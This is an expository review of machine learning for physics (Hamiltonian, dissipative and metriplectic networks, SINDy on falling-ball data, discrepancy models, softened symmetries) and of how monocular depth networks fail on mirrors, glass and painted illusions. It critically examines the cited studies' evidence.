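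The team tried Wan on a photograph of a real lamp, without further training. Under six new earthquake records, the timing of the swing fitted lengths of 1.44 to 1.63 metres, close to the 1.41 to 1.57 metres the team estimated from the lamp's shape. This is encouraging, but the team could compare Wan's output only with the equation, since nobody had shaken the real lamp.

The equation is an idealisation. The simulated rod is rigid, the ceiling moves only from side to side, and the lamp stays in one plane. Earthquakes also move ceilings up and down and towards the camera, and a lamp on a cord can swing in an ellipse. The study gives good evidence that ordinary video training can teach a model the terms of a simple law, at least for smooth motion in views like those used in training. Extending that claim to real rooms would require filming a real lamp on a shaking platform from several angles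 and measuring its position independently.

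## Building idealised physics into a learner and measuring what it misses

The lamp generators learned the terms of the pendulum law from video alone. Since 2019, researchers have also tried building part of the physics into a network, so that it has less to learn. They usually build in an idealisation, such as a world without friction, and the network makes a systematic error wherever the idealisation fails. A second model can sometimes learn that error, but can also hide it.

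### One function for the whole motion

Physicists can describe a frictionless system by its positions $q$ and momenta $p$ and derive the motion from a single function $H(q,p)$, the Hamiltonian, which usually equals the total energy:

$$\frac{dq}{dt}=\frac{\partial H}{\partial p},\qquad \frac{dp}{dt}=-\frac{\partial H}{\partial q}.$$

For a pendulum of unit mass and length, $H=p^2/2-k\cos q$. The first equation then gives $dq/dt=p$ and the second $dp/dt=-k\sin q$, which is the familiar pendulum law. $H$ stays constant along the motion because its two sources of change cancel:

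$$\frac{dH}{dt}=\frac{\partial H}{\partial q}\frac{\partial H}{\partial p}-\frac{\partial H}{\partial p}\frac{\partial H}{\partial q}=0.$$

This works for any function $H(q,p)$, including a wrong one. Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019), in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, used it as follows:

1. The network receives $q$ and $p$ and outputs one number, $\hat H$.
2. Software differentiates that number with respect to $q$ and $p$.
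3. Hamilton's equations turn the derivatives into predicted rates of change.
4. Training adjusts the network until these rates match the ones in the data.

An ordinary network outputs the two rates directly, so its simulated pendulum can slowly gain or lose energy. The Hamiltonian network keeps $\hat H$ constant apart from small numerical errors, but the true energy stays constant only to the extent that $\hat H$ resembles it.

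The ordinary and Hamiltonian networks fitted individual data points from a simulated spring and pendulum about equally well. When Greydanus and colleagues used the networks to predict motion over time, the ordinary one drifted away from the true motion, while the Hamiltonian one stayed close to it. They also trained a version on pendulum videos, using two latent numbers and adding a penalty that pushed the second to behave like the rate of change of the first.

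The Hamiltonian network did less well on the real pendulum. Friction slowly drained the pendulum's measured energy, while the network's energy stayed roughly constant. Greydanus and colleagues called this a fundamental limitation. Sosanya and Greydanus (2022), in *Dissipative Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, later found that the Hamiltonian network's squared error in energy on the real pendulum was about eight times that of an ordinary network.

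### Where the benefit comes from

Energy conservation seemed the obvious reason the Hamiltonian network did better on systems without friction. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) tested this explanation in *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, using simulated chains of pendulums and springs that conserve energy exactly.

They first compared errors in energy with errors in the predicted motion. The two errors rose together, along the same line for both kinds of network, so a Hamiltonian network conserved the true energy no better than an ordinary network with equally accurate predictions. Next they tested symplecticity. Hamiltonian motion is symplectic, which means it preserves areas in the plane of $q$ and $p$. They penalised an ordinary network for violating this property, but its long rollouts did not improve, even when the violations became very small.

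Second-order structure did help. Gruver and colleagues gave the ordinary network the equation $dq/dt=v$, so it had to learn only the acceleration. It then matched the Hamiltonian network on many systems. Many Hamiltonian networks already contain this structure, because their designers split the energy into a kinetic and a potential part. The equation is true by definition, so building it in does no harm when a system loses energy to friction.

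A gap remained for systems described by angles, where the energy is a simpler function than the acceleration. For two equal rods with unit point masses at their ends and unit gravity, the energy is

$$H=\frac{p_1^2+2p_2^2-2p_1p_2\cos(\theta_1-\theta_2)}{2\left(1+\sin^2(\theta_1-\theta_2)\right)}-2\cos\theta_1-\cos\theta_2.$$

Differentiating the fraction produces many more terms, and an ordinary network has to learn all of them.

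On pendulums with drag, the second-order network did nearly as well as a more complicated Hamiltonian network with an added forcing term. On simulated robots, which have motors and touch the ground, the second-order network did best and the plain Hamiltonian network did worse than the ordinary network. On a magnetic pendulum and a spinning rotor, an ordinary network beat both the second-order and Hamiltonian networks.

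### What conservation still buys

More recent evidence suggests that conservation has some value of its own. Kemunto, Gaba and Tewe (2026), in *A matched-integrator evaluation of Hamiltonian neural networks on pendulum and Kepler dynamics*, compared a Hamiltonian network with an ordinary one of nearly equal size, using the same simulated data and integration method for both. Over about 16 swings of a frictionless pendulum, the ordinary network's energy error kept growing and reached 0.0091. The Hamiltonian network's error levelled off early at 0.00022, 42 times smaller. Neither network had second-order structure built in, so such structure cannot explain the difference.

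A short calculation makes the levelling off less surprising. Suppose that each network's rates of change are wrong by at most $\delta$. Gruver and colleagues prove that the energy error after a time $T$ is then at most $T\delta G$, where $G$ is the steepest slope of the true energy. They add that a Hamiltonian network has no better guarantee, because small errors in slope can add up to a large error in $\hat H$. But within a bounded region they can add up only so far. Since $\hat H$ stays constant, any change in the true energy equals the change in $H-\hat H$ between the first state and the last. That change is at most $\delta$ times the distance between the two states, provided that the bound on the error holds everywhere between them. For a region of width $W$,

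$$|\Delta H|\le\delta W,$$

however long the rollout lasts. If we put in the typical errors that Kemunto and colleagues measured, the two limits come to roughly 0.06 for the ordinary network and 0.001 for the Hamiltonian one. Both measured errors lie below them.

Gruver and colleagues saw the energy error grow with time in Hamiltonian networks too, perhaps because long chains reach states that the training data barely covers. A direct test would add a second-order network to the matched comparison. Until someone runs it, we know that conservation helps a network without second-order structure, at least on simple systems, but not how much it helps a network that already has that structure.

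Conserving $\hat H$ also does not make it accurate. Li, Yang and Allen-Blanchette (2026), in *Improving Hamiltonian Learning through Local Energy Decomposition*, point out that standard networks tend to learn smooth functions and so miss fine detail in the energy. Their network splits the energy into terms for individual interactions and reuses a learned term wherever the same interaction recurs. It gave better long rollouts than other networks that preserve physical structure, and it performed better at energies outside the training range. This improvement comes from a further assumption about which parts of the system interact.

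### Adding friction

Sosanya and Greydanus dealt with friction by adding a second learned function, $D(q,p)$:

$$\frac{dq}{dt}=\frac{\partial H}{\partial p}+\frac{\partial D}{\partial q},\qquad \frac{dp}{dt}=-\frac{\partial H}{\partial q}+\frac{\partial D}{\partial p}.$$

The mean squared errors in energy were:

| Network | Damped spring (simulated) | Real pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0000060 | 0.0012 |
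| Hamiltonian | 0.29 | 0.010 |
| Hamiltonian with friction | 0.0000036 | 0.0011 |

The second function corrected the errors that strict conservation had caused, but on the real pendulum it did barely better than the ordinary network. The function's main advantage is that one can change the friction after training. Sosanya and Greydanus trained on a spring with a friction coefficient of 2, rescaled $D$, and closely predicted the motion for coefficients of 1 and 4.

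The training data don't guarantee this success, because they don't fix the division between $H$ and $D$. For that spring, with unit mass and stiffness, the physically correct division is

$$H=\tfrac12(q^2+p^2),\qquad D=-p^2.$$

But $H=\frac12(q+p)^2$ with $D=-\frac12(q^2+p^2)$ gives exactly the same motion: $dq/dt=p$ and $dp/dt=-q-2p$. If we double $D$ to double the friction, the correct pair still gives $dq/dt=p$, but this one gives $dq/dt=p-q$, so the mass moves even when its momentum is zero. The network evidently learned something close to the correct division, although its training objective did not require it to.

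Port-Hamiltonian networks learn friction and outside forces along with the energy. They rule out the false division by letting friction act only on the momentum. *Discovering Phase Space Structure in Learned Hamiltonian Systems* (2025) describes one that works in learned coordinates, so nobody has to supply the correct positions and momenta in advance.

One can also keep a single function and let it depend on time, as *Lagrangian and Hamiltonian Neural Networks With a Dissipative System* (2026) does. For example, the motion of a spring with damping $\gamma$ follows from

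$$H=\tfrac12e^{-\gamma t}p^2+\tfrac12e^{\gamma t}\omega^2q^2,$$

which is neither constant nor equal to the energy. Hamilton's equations alone therefore don't force a network to conserve energy. The constraint comes from the extra assumption that $H$ does not change with time.

### Two containers of gas

The energy that a pendulum loses does not vanish, since it warms the pivot and the air. A model that includes the heat can therefore conserve total energy and still describe friction. Gruber, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Parameterized Neural Metriplectic Systems*, built a network on this idea. It learns an energy $E$ and an entropy $S$, and moves the state $x$ according to

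$$\frac{dx}{dt}=L\nabla E+M\nabla S.$$

The matrix $L$ is antisymmetric, $M$ is symmetric and positive semidefinite, and the network constructs them so that $L\nabla S=0$ and $M\nabla E=0$. As a result, the total energy $E$ stays constant and the entropy $S$ never falls.

One test simulates two containers of gas separated by a movable wall that lets heat through. The wall oscillates, and the flow of heat gradually brings it to rest. A network that conserved an energy depending only on the wall's position and momentum would keep the wall oscillating forever, whereas one that conserved the total energy, including heat, could let it come to rest. Gruber and colleagues trained several networks on the first fifth of one simulated run and scored their predictions of the wall's motion over the whole run. Their own network had an average error of 0.08, compared with 0.25 for an unconstrained one,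 although it never saw the entropies during training.

The lower error can't be due to the conservation laws alone, because an earlier network that obeyed both laws also scored 0.25. A third network, which was trained with a penalty for breaking the laws but could still break them, scored 0.26. Gruber and colleagues used a single starting state and repeated the training only three times, so these differences are not very reliable. But the example shows that the choice of which quantity to conserve matters.

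### Balls dropped from a bridge

Hamiltonian networks assume a general form for the law. In *Discovery of Physics from Data* (2019), de Silva, Higdon and colleagues assumed less and tested whether a program could find the law of falling bodies from rough measurements. In June 2013, experimenters dropped each of a collection of balls twice from a bridge about 35 metres high in Vancouver, and filmed them with a hand-held tablet at 15 frames per second. The study analysed ten balls: a golf ball, a baseball, a tennis ball, a volleyball, two basketballs and four whiffle balls (light plastic balls with holes). The camera shook, the wind may have interfered, and some balls took noticeably longer to fall on one drop than on the other. The team considered these flaws realistic, since someone who doesn't yet understand a phenomenon doesn't know what to control.

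They used SINDy, short for sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics, which looks for an equation with few terms:

1. Estimate the velocity $v$ and acceleration from the recorded heights $x$.
2. List candidate terms for the acceleration. Here these were a constant and all products of $x$ and $v$ up to the third degree.
3. Find the weights that best reproduce the estimated acceleration.
4. Delete every term whose weight is below a threshold, fit the rest again, and repeat until no more terms drop out.

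Noise makes the first step, estimating a ball's acceleration, difficult. The simplest estimate combines three successive heights, just as a planet's acceleration follows from three successive positions. The team put the error in each height at about 5 centimetres, which at 15 frames per second would make the error in the acceleration about 28 metres per second squared, nearly three times gravity. They therefore first smoothed the heights over 35 frames, which is most of a fall.

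When SINDy fitted each ball separately, most of the equations contained a force that depended on height, and two contained no air resistance. For the tennis ball's first drop, the fitted acceleration was $-14.9+0.11x-0.29v$.

### Assuming a shared law

De Silva and colleagues then added the assumption that all the balls obey the same kind of law. The program now had to keep or delete each term for all ten balls together, although the weights could still differ. Every equation came down to a constant and a term in $v$, the same form as for Norton's falling body. Here are the accelerations for four of the balls:

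| Ball | First drop | Second drop |
|---|---|---|
| Whiffle ball | $-9.81-0.56v$ | $-9.79-0.48v$ |
| Tennis ball | $-9.08-0.13v$ | $-8.64-0.12v$ |
| Golf ball | $-9.34+0.05v$ | $-9.44-0.03v$ |
| Blue basketball | $-6.71+0.15v$ | $-7.50+0.07v$ |

Since $v$ is negative during a fall, $-0.56v$ is an upward push, as air resistance should be. In simulations with known linear drag, the shared assumption let the program recover the right terms with up to half a metre of noise in the heights, while separate fits did poorly at every noise level.

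The team also fitted equations to one drop and used them to predict the other. Adding linear drag to a constant acceleration greatly reduced the error. Adding a term in $v^2$ made little further difference, and more complicated equations did slightly worse. When the team extended the forecasts to 15 seconds, the most complicated equation for the golf ball predicted that its downward speed would grow without limit after about seven seconds.

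Several discrepancies remain. The constant term ranges from 6.7 to 9.8, so these equations don't show that gravity accelerates all the balls equally. The drag terms for the baseball and both basketballs have the wrong sign, which would speed the balls up. The volleyball's drag is almost three times as large on its second drop as on its first. The drag is also proportional to $v$, although it should be closer to proportional to $v^2$ for most of the fall.

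### What the threshold deletes

De Silva and colleagues explain the missing $v^2$ term partly by noise and partly by its small weight. The weight is small only because of the units. For a tennis ball, the textbook formula gives a weight of about 0.018 per metre, yet at 20 metres per second the drag is 7.3 metres per second squared, three quarters of the acceleration due to gravity. In the shared fit, the program kept a term only if the absolute values of its weights for the ten balls added up to at least 1.5. The team estimated that no ball's true weight was above 0.08, so the correct weights would have added up to at most 0.8, and the program would have deleted the term even with perfect data. Measuring lengths in units of ten metres would have made these weights ten times larger and left the weights of the linear terms unchanged.

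One of the study's simulations without noise supports this explanation. With realistic drag and a threshold of 0.1, SINDy returned a constant acceleration of $-6.345$. With a threshold of 0.004, it returned $-9.810-0.005v+0.17v^2$. The positive sign of the $v^2$ term is right for a falling ball, although De Silva and colleagues call the term nonphysical. Because $v^2$ is positive whichever way the ball moves, a positive coefficient means an upward force, which is the direction of drag during a fall. The 0.17 is probably a misprint for 0.017, because 0.17 would make the average acceleration over the simulated fall only 2.3, whereas 0.017 gives about 6.3, in line with the first fit. SINDy therefore apparently found the textbook law on clean data once the threshold was low enough.

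### Learning the discrepancy

Instead of searching for the whole law, one can keep a known law and learn only what it misses. Ebers, Steele and Kutz (2023), in *Discrepancy Modeling Framework*, distinguish two ways to do this. If $f$ is the known law, one can correct the law itself,

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=f(x)+\delta(x),$$

or leave the law alone and correct its predictions by adding a learned error to them.

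They compared correcting the law with correcting the predictions on a standard model of an oscillator to which they had added a small extra force, $0.01x^3$. When used to correct the law, all four learning methods, including SINDy and a neural network, recovered the missing force, and the forecasts became almost exact. When used to correct the predictions, SINDy failed, and the other three fitted the training period but forecast badly.

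The small-angle pendulum shows why, because the force that the simple law leaves out, $k(\theta-\sin\theta)$, is the same function of the angle however the swing begins. The error in position grows with time and depends on the width of the swing, so a correction learned from one swing is wrong for a wider or narrower one. Correcting the predictions makes more sense when the law is right and the sensor is wrong. In a simulated spring whose sensor read 1 per cent too high, every method learned the bias. Ebers and colleagues also warn that no method can learn missing physics that is smaller than the random error, and that using no correction is sometimes best.

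### How a correction hides the evidence

Flexible corrections carry another risk. Suppose a tennis ball's true acceleration is $-9.8+0.017v^2$, and we fit

$$\frac{dv}{dt}=-G+\delta(v),$$

where $G$ is the strength of gravity and $\delta$ can be any function. Every value of $G$ fits perfectly, because $\delta(v)=G-9.8+0.017v^2$ makes up the difference. Even a negative $G$, which would make gravity push upwards, fits just as well. A good fit by the combined model is therefore no evidence for the law inside it.

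One natural remedy, penalising large corrections so that the known law explains as much as possible, gives the wrong answer here. The correction has the smallest mean square when $G$ equals the average acceleration over the fall, so the program would report a gravity of 6.3. SINDy's $-6.345$ is wrong for the same reason, because the constant term had absorbed the drag. De Silva and colleagues also found that a linear law with a gravity of 12.7 and a drag coefficient of 0.53 closely reproduces the realistic fall.

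Knowing something about the correction works better than preferring a small one. Air does not push on a ball at rest in still air, so $\delta(0)$ must be zero, and this alone gives $G=9.8$ if the recording includes the slow start of the fall. A second ball with the same size and surface but twice the mass provides another check. Its acceleration from drag is half as large at the same speed, so the true corrections are $0.017v^2$ and $0.0085v^2$. With $G$ fixed at 6.3, they become $-3.5+0.017v^2$ and $-3.5+0.0085v^2$. The second is no longer half the first, which shows that the value of gravity is wrong even though each ball's motion fits perfectly on its own.

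Newton's theory left astronomers little room to adjust its predictions, so they noticed that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than the theory predicts. If they had given every planet its own flexible correction, Mercury's correction would have absorbed the excess, and general relativity would have lost one of its first pieces of evidence. It is therefore safer to fit the rigid law and study its residuals before adding anything that can remove them.

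### Symmetries that hold only roughly

Designers often build in symmetry as well as conservation. A model has rotational symmetry if rotating the starting state rotates the predicted motion by the same amount. In mechanics, this symmetry is linked to conservation of angular momentum, and a network may learn some of it without a built-in constraint. When Kemunto and colleagues trained their networks on orbits in three dimensions, angular momentum drifted 4.2 times less in the Hamiltonian network than in the ordinary one, although neither had a rotational constraint. Bao likewise searched for a conserved quantity in a trained world model that had no such constraint, and found one that resembled energy.

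Real surroundings usually break a symmetry slightly. A puck at rest in the middle of a round, frictionless table looks the same after any rotation, so a perfectly symmetric network has to predict that the puck stays put. If the table tilts by one degree, the puck accelerates at 0.17 metres per second squared and moves 77 centimetres in three seconds, but the network will still predict that it stays put, however much data it is trained on.

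A softened constraint adds a part that may break the symmetry and penalises its size. In the simplest case, this part is one constant acceleration $b$, estimated from $n$ readings $y_i$. Minimising

$$\sum_{i=1}^n(y_i-b)^2+\lambda b^2\qquad\text{gives}\qquad b=\frac{n}{n+\lambda}\,\bar y,$$

where $\bar y$ is the average reading. A suitable $\lambda$ is $\sigma^2/\tau^2$, where $\sigma$ is the typical error of a reading and $\tau$ the size of violation that one expects. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $\tau=0.1$, $\lambda$ is 25. After 5 readings the model accepts a sixth of the apparent tilt, and after 225 it accepts nine tenths. On a level table, the caution pays off at first, because the false tilt after 5 readings is typically 0.04 instead of 0.22. Marc Finzi, Gregory Benton and Andrew Gordon Wilson applied the same idea to whole networks in 2021, by adding an unconstrained path to each symmetric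 layer and making training favour the symmetric one.

Softening a constraint doesn't always help. Gruver and colleagues found no benefit from penalising violations of symplecticity, even though their systems were exactly symplectic. In the gas experiment, the network with softened laws did no better than the unconstrained one.

The part that breaks the symmetry is also a discrepancy model and has the same weakness. It captures the fact that one direction differs from the others, but not whether the table or the camera is the cause. If the camera looks down at a slight angle, for instance, pucks moving away from it appear to slow down. Turning the camera by 90 degrees about the vertical can show which is responsible. If the odd direction stays fixed relative to the table, the table is tilted. If it turns with the camera, the camera's view is the cause, and the symmetric law may be exactly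 right.

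## How depth estimation fails on mirrors, glass and pictures

A tilted camera can also cause errors in monocular depth estimation, in which a network estimates a distance for every pixel of a single photograph. A robot or a phone can use this method to estimate distances without a second camera or a laser. Networks now do it well in ordinary rooms. *Plausible Is Not Proven* (Ali, Rayyan and colleagues, 2026) tested a popular small network, Depth Anything V2 Small, on 654 indoor photographs. On average, the estimated distance was wrong by a factor of more than 1.25 for only 2.7 per cent of an image's pixels. Errors can be much larger on mirrors, glass and pictures of other scenes, where the nearest surface is not where the image suggests.

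### What one image leaves open

A typical depth network cuts the image into patches, computes a list of numbers for each patch from all the patches, and turns these lists into one value per pixel. Training adjusts the network until the values match depths from laser scanners, depth cameras, stereo photographs or simulators. Many networks output inverse depth, $1/Z$, instead of depth, $Z$.

A single image cannot fix the size of a scene. By the pinhole formula $x=fX/Z$, doubling every length leaves the picture unchanged, so a perfect doll's house looks like a house. Training often leaves a second number open as well. Engineers combine data from many sources, and some of these, such as 3D films, give inverse depth with an unknown offset. They therefore let the training objective ignore both the scale and the offset, and testers do the same. If $q_i$ is the network's output at pixel $i$ and $d_i$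 the measured depth, Ali and colleagues choose

$$(s,t)=\arg\min_{s,t}\sum_i\left(s\,q_i+t-\frac{1}{d_i}\right)^2$$

and take $1/(s\,q_i+t)$ as the predicted depth. The measurements supply two numbers for every image, so a good score does not show that the network knows how big the room is.

The unknown shift matters more than one might expect. Objects at 2 and 4 metres have inverse depths of 0.5 and 0.25. Adding 0.25 to each puts them at 1.33 and 2 metres, so even the claim that one object is twice as far away as the other depends on the shift. Flatness does not. Dividing the equation of a plane, $aX+bY+cZ=1$, by $Z$ gives

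$$\frac1Z=\frac{a\,x+b\,y}{f}+c.$$

Inverse depth changes at a constant rate across a flat surface, and it still does after scaling by $s$ and shifting by $t$. If a network predicts bumps on a flat wall, no choice of $s$ and $t$ can remove them.

### Height in the picture

Many different scenes can produce the same image, so a network has to rely on regularities in its training data to estimate depth. In 2019 Tom van Dijk and Guido de Croon edited street photographs to find which regularities four depth networks for driving used. The networks estimated a car's distance from its vertical position in the image and ignored its apparent size.

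A network can estimate distance from an object's vertical position in the image because a point on flat ground at distance $Z$ appears $fh/Z$ pixels below the horizon, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels and $h$ is the camera's height. With a focal length of 700 pixels and a camera 1.5 metres up, the wheels of a car 30 metres away are 35 pixels below the horizon. If the camera tilts down by one degree, everything in the picture moves up by about 12 pixels. A network that measures from the horizon's usual position will then put the car at 46 metres. Van Dijk and de Croon found that the networks only partly corrected for such tilts.

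The rule also works for obstacles that were absent from the training data, as long as they stand on the road. It fails for a car on a poster or in a mirror. Newer networks train on millions of photographs from many cameras, so assuming a single camera height would not work for them. Some of the later evidence concerns how much these networks depend on what surrounds a surface.

### Relief on flat surfaces

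Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2025), in *The 3D Mirage*, collected 468 photographs of street paintings, murals and advertisements that appear to have depth. They outlined each painted surface by hand, leaving out real people and objects in front of it. They also cropped each photograph in four ways that kept the painting but removed much of its surroundings, which gave 1,872 pairs of a full view and a crop. A depth network should predict the same flat surface in both images of a pair.

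Their main score needs no measured depths:

1. Rescale the predicted values inside the outline to a standard range.
2. For each pixel, compare its value with those of its neighbours through $v_1-2v_2+v_3$, which is zero on an even slope.
3. Add up the largest tenth of these differences, and combine the totals for the full views and the crops.

As a control, the team edited the illusion out of the picture and kept the surroundings. The score fell from about 861 to 54, so most of the relief came from the painted pattern rather than the outline or the cropping. The 17 released networks they tested scored between 460 and 2,083.

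Step 1 removes the scale, so the score can't be used to determine whether the false relief is two centimetres deep or two metres. The score is also a poor way to rank networks, because the team applied it to each network's own output, and some networks output depth instead of inverse depth. On a flat pavement, depth follows the curve $fh/y$, where $y$ is the distance below the horizon, so a network that outputs exactly the right depth would still be scored as showing some relief.

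Nguyen and colleagues then trained about 4 million added weights in the large version of Depth Anything V2 to flatten the outlined surfaces and leave the rest of each image alone. The score fell by 94 per cent, from 995 to 59. A large fall was to be expected, because the training penalised almost the same differences that the score adds up. Better evidence comes from a separate set of illusions with depths from stereo cameras. On that set, the share of pixels whose disparity was wrong by more than two pixels fell from 61 to 27 per cent, close to the result for methods that use both stereo images.

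A low score can also come from a network that is bad at depth estimation in general. The network whose whole encoder was retrained had the lowest score, 28, but it picked the nearer of two points correctly only 59 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. The version with added weights was correct 96 per cent of the time.

The team did not test real potholes, kerbs or speed bumps. From a single viewpoint, a perfect painting of a pothole and a real pothole give the same image, so a network that predicts a flat surface for the painting will predict one for the pothole too. In practice, brush marks or lighting may distinguish the painting from a real hole, but only a test on real holes would show whether the network uses these cues.

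### Behind the glass

Karim and colleagues tested twelve released depth-estimation networks on single images. They fitted the scale and shift of the predicted depths using only the area outside each mirror or picture, then applied them inside, so the fit could not hide an error there. On average, the networks placed the first physical surface behind the glass in 36.9 per cent of 123 mirror images. On 404 photographs of printed sheets, posters and monitors, the networks' errors were larger inside the pictured area than outside it 33.4 per cent of the time.

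Neither percentage means much without a baseline. If any distance behind the glass counts, a network whose errors fell evenly on both sides would put the surface behind the glass about half the time. If pictures were exactly as hard as their surroundings, the error would be larger inside the picture than outside it in about half of the photographs. The sizes of the errors are more informative. For eleven of the twelve networks, the error inside the mirrors was 1.7 to 5.5 times the error outside. The error was larger inside for 59 per cent of the posters but only about 12 per cent of the monitors, so the kind of picture matters too.

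Karim and colleagues write that the number of parameters carries no signal. That is true across all twelve networks, but three of the families include more than one size:

| Family | Parameters (millions) | Surface behind the glass | Larger error inside a picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2 | 25 / 98 / 335 | 33% / 30% / 28% | 28% / 33% / 36% |
| Depth Anything 3 | 25 / 98 / 411 | 59% / 57% / 42% | 68% / 37% / 35% |
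| Metric3D | 38 / 343 | 67% / 33% | 33% / 30% |

In every family, the larger networks put the surface behind the glass less often, but on pictures the larger versions of Depth Anything V2 did worse than the smaller ones. Depth Anything 3 did worse on mirrors than its predecessor at each size.

The rankings also depend on the dataset. The large Metric3D was the only network with smaller errors inside these mirrors than outside. But on the indoor videos that Karim and colleagues used to test abstention, its depth estimates were more than 10 per cent out for 75 per cent of mirror surfaces, the worst result of the twelve networks.

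A window pane and the garden behind it are both real surfaces, but most networks can report only one depth per pixel. A robot needs the distance to the pane, while a photographer focusing on the garden needs the distance to the garden. On a dataset in which people had labelled the layers, Depth Pro put 84 per cent of point pairs in the right depth order when there was a single layer and 67 per cent when there were several. Some of that drop may be because the question is less clear with several layers.

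### Reference depths that are wrong in the same places

Many depth cameras send out infrared light and work out distances from what comes back. A mirror may reflect the light away, so that the camera records nothing, or the light may travel on to a reflected object and return by the same route. If the mirror is 2 metres away and a chair stands 3 metres in front of the mirror, the camera can record 5 metres. A network that treats the reflection as a real chair will also output 5 metres, and a tester who trusts the depth camera will mark this as correct. Stereo photographs have the same problem, because matching the two images of the reflected chair also gives 5 metres. With glass, the light may pass through, so that the camera measures the distance to the wall behind.

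People therefore marked each mirror and placed its plane by hand in the mirror dataset that Karim and colleagues used. These planes contain human errors, but not errors caused by the reflection.

Paper and screens are easier to measure, but their reference depths can be wrong too. Karim and colleagues found that the published reference for one group of monitors placed the screen about three pixels of disparity too near, compared with the dataset's own stereo photographs. The still edges of the screen had the same offset, so the moving picture did not cause the error. With that reference, a network that placed the screen correctly would usually have counted as fooled. The team rebuilt the reference from the photographs before scoring any network against it.

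### Giving a model misleading depth

*When Depth Lies* (Yin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests how well vision-language models, which answer questions about images, handle depth maps like these. Its benchmark, MIRA-Bench, has 14,140 questions about 1,011 photographs of mirrors, glass, water and other reflective surfaces, each paired with a depth map. Some questions ask whether an object is visible directly, in a reflection or both ways. Others ask where a reflected object really is, or whether moving the camera in a given direction risks a collision. The best of ten models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, got 40.1 per cent right. Guessing would give 14.1 per cent, while people got 85.0 per cent without the depth maps and 90.7 per cent with them.

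The team tested one model, Qwen3.5-9B, with and without a depth map. With the map, its overall score hardly changed (30.3 to 29.6 per cent), but its accuracy on collision risk fell from 52.6 to 36.0 per cent. The published percentages imply about 175 collision questions, so it answered about 29 fewer correctly.

Yin and colleagues conclude that distorted depth misled the model. To rule out that any extra input would do the same, they gave four models 10,000 questions about scenes without mirrors, and adding depth lowered accuracy by less than one point. This control is weak because the overall change in the mirror scenes was also less than one point. The large drop was in collision questions, but the control asked about spatial relations. Asking the same collision questions in rooms without mirrors would be a fairer test.

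People, however, did better with the depth maps, presumably because they could tell which parts to ignore. SpatialRGPT, a model designed to use depth, also improved slightly on a subset of the questions. The annotators consulted the depth maps to settle some of the correct answers, so although two reviewers checked every answer, the answer key isn't fully independent of the maps whose errors it is meant to reveal.

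### Do better labels fix the problem?

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OptiGeo* (a different team from the one that studied orbits), regard mirrors and glass as local failures of networks that are otherwise sound. They blame the training labels. If a depth camera reports the wall behind a glass door, a network trained to match the camera will learn to leave out the door. Their remedy works as follows:

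1. Train a large network, the teacher, only on simulated scenes, where the true depth is known.
2. Run the teacher on a real photograph and fit its output to the depth camera's readings with one scale and one shift.
3. Drop the tenth of the pixels where the two disagree most, and fit again.
4. Train a small network on the teacher's fitted depths instead of the camera's, and add about 7,000 rendered images, some of them of cups and wine glasses.

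The small network, with 30 million parameters, had an average error of 1.9 per cent on real photographs of transparent objects, matching that of networks ten times its size. Versions with 314 and 940 million parameters reached 1.5 and 1.2 per cent.

This supports the view that better networks make smaller errors, but the errors are averaged over the whole image. If glass objects fill 5 per cent of the picture and their depths are 20 per cent out, they add only one percentage point to the average error. We would expect a low average if the failures are local, so it doesn't show that the network estimates the depth of the glass correctly.

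A smaller experiment tested the explanation more directly by using the same network and photographs and changing only the labels. The error was 2.74 per cent with the original labels, 2.53 with the teacher's depths fitted to all the pixels, and 2.24 when the fit left out the worst 10 per cent of pixels. Leaving out 5 per cent gave 2.51, hardly better than leaving out none, and leaving out 15 per cent gave 2.72, almost as bad as the original labels. Liu and colleagues nevertheless call the method reasonably stable across cut-offs. The differences look more like variation between training runs than an effect of the cut-off. If so, the improvement from 2.74 to 2.53 may also be partly due to chance.

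The robot trial is more impressive. A four-legged robot had to reach a goal in three places with transparent obstacles, 20 times in each. It succeeded in 6 of 60 attempts with a depth camera and in 47 of 60 with the network. This is direct evidence that the network is adequate for avoiding glass in those three places. It also shows that a local error can decide whether the robot reaches its goal. But the trial compares the network with a faulty sensor and not with another network, so it can't show that the corrected labels caused the improvement. Liu and colleagues say their network may still fail on large glass doors and windows.

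### Testing the explanations

Nguyen and colleagues attribute false relief to assumptions that networks learn in training, such as that complex patterns usually belong to solid shapes. Liu and colleagues blame wrong labels. Both explanations are plausible, but Ali and colleagues show that plausibility is weak evidence. They wrote a program that finds regions where the predicted depth is badly wrong and gives each one a likely cause: an object's edge, a thin object, a lack of texture, a reflection or poor light. It can also leave the cause unassigned. The program found 6,325 such regions in the predictions of Depth Anything V2 Small. The team then tested the causes it assigned in four ways.

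The first test compared the labels with annotations of the scenes. On real photographs, a region that people had annotated as reflective got a higher reflection score than another region 83 per cent of the time, where chance is 50 per cent. On simulated images the figure fell to 39 per cent. The program had given the most weight to missing sensor readings nearby, which simulated images don't have. It had detected places where the depth camera failed, which in real photographs are often mirrors and windows.

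In the second test, five people judged 300 regions without seeing the program's labels. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. The program agreed with the raters' consensus on 22 per cent of the regions, when chance would give about 18, so $\kappa$ was only 0.05. But the raters did not agree well with one another either (0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and three of them were authors of the paper. The result therefore counts against naming causes by eye as much as against the program.

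The third test edited the images. Enlarging them improved depth estimates more in regions labelled as edges than in similar regions without the label, but three other edits did not support the labels they tested. A separate edit removed shiny reflections from simulated images, and errors fell more where the reflections had been stronger. So reflections do seem to cause depth errors, although the program puts its reflection label on the wrong regions.

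Finally, the team fine-tuned the network with extra weight on the diagnosed regions. These are the average errors on test images when those regions made up 20 per cent of the training loss:

| Fine-tuning | Object edges | Walls and ceilings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4% | 4.7% |
| All pixels weighted equally | 9.3% | 4.4% |
| Extra weight on random regions | 9.3% | 4.4% |
| Extra weight on the diagnosed regions | 11.3% | 4.8% |

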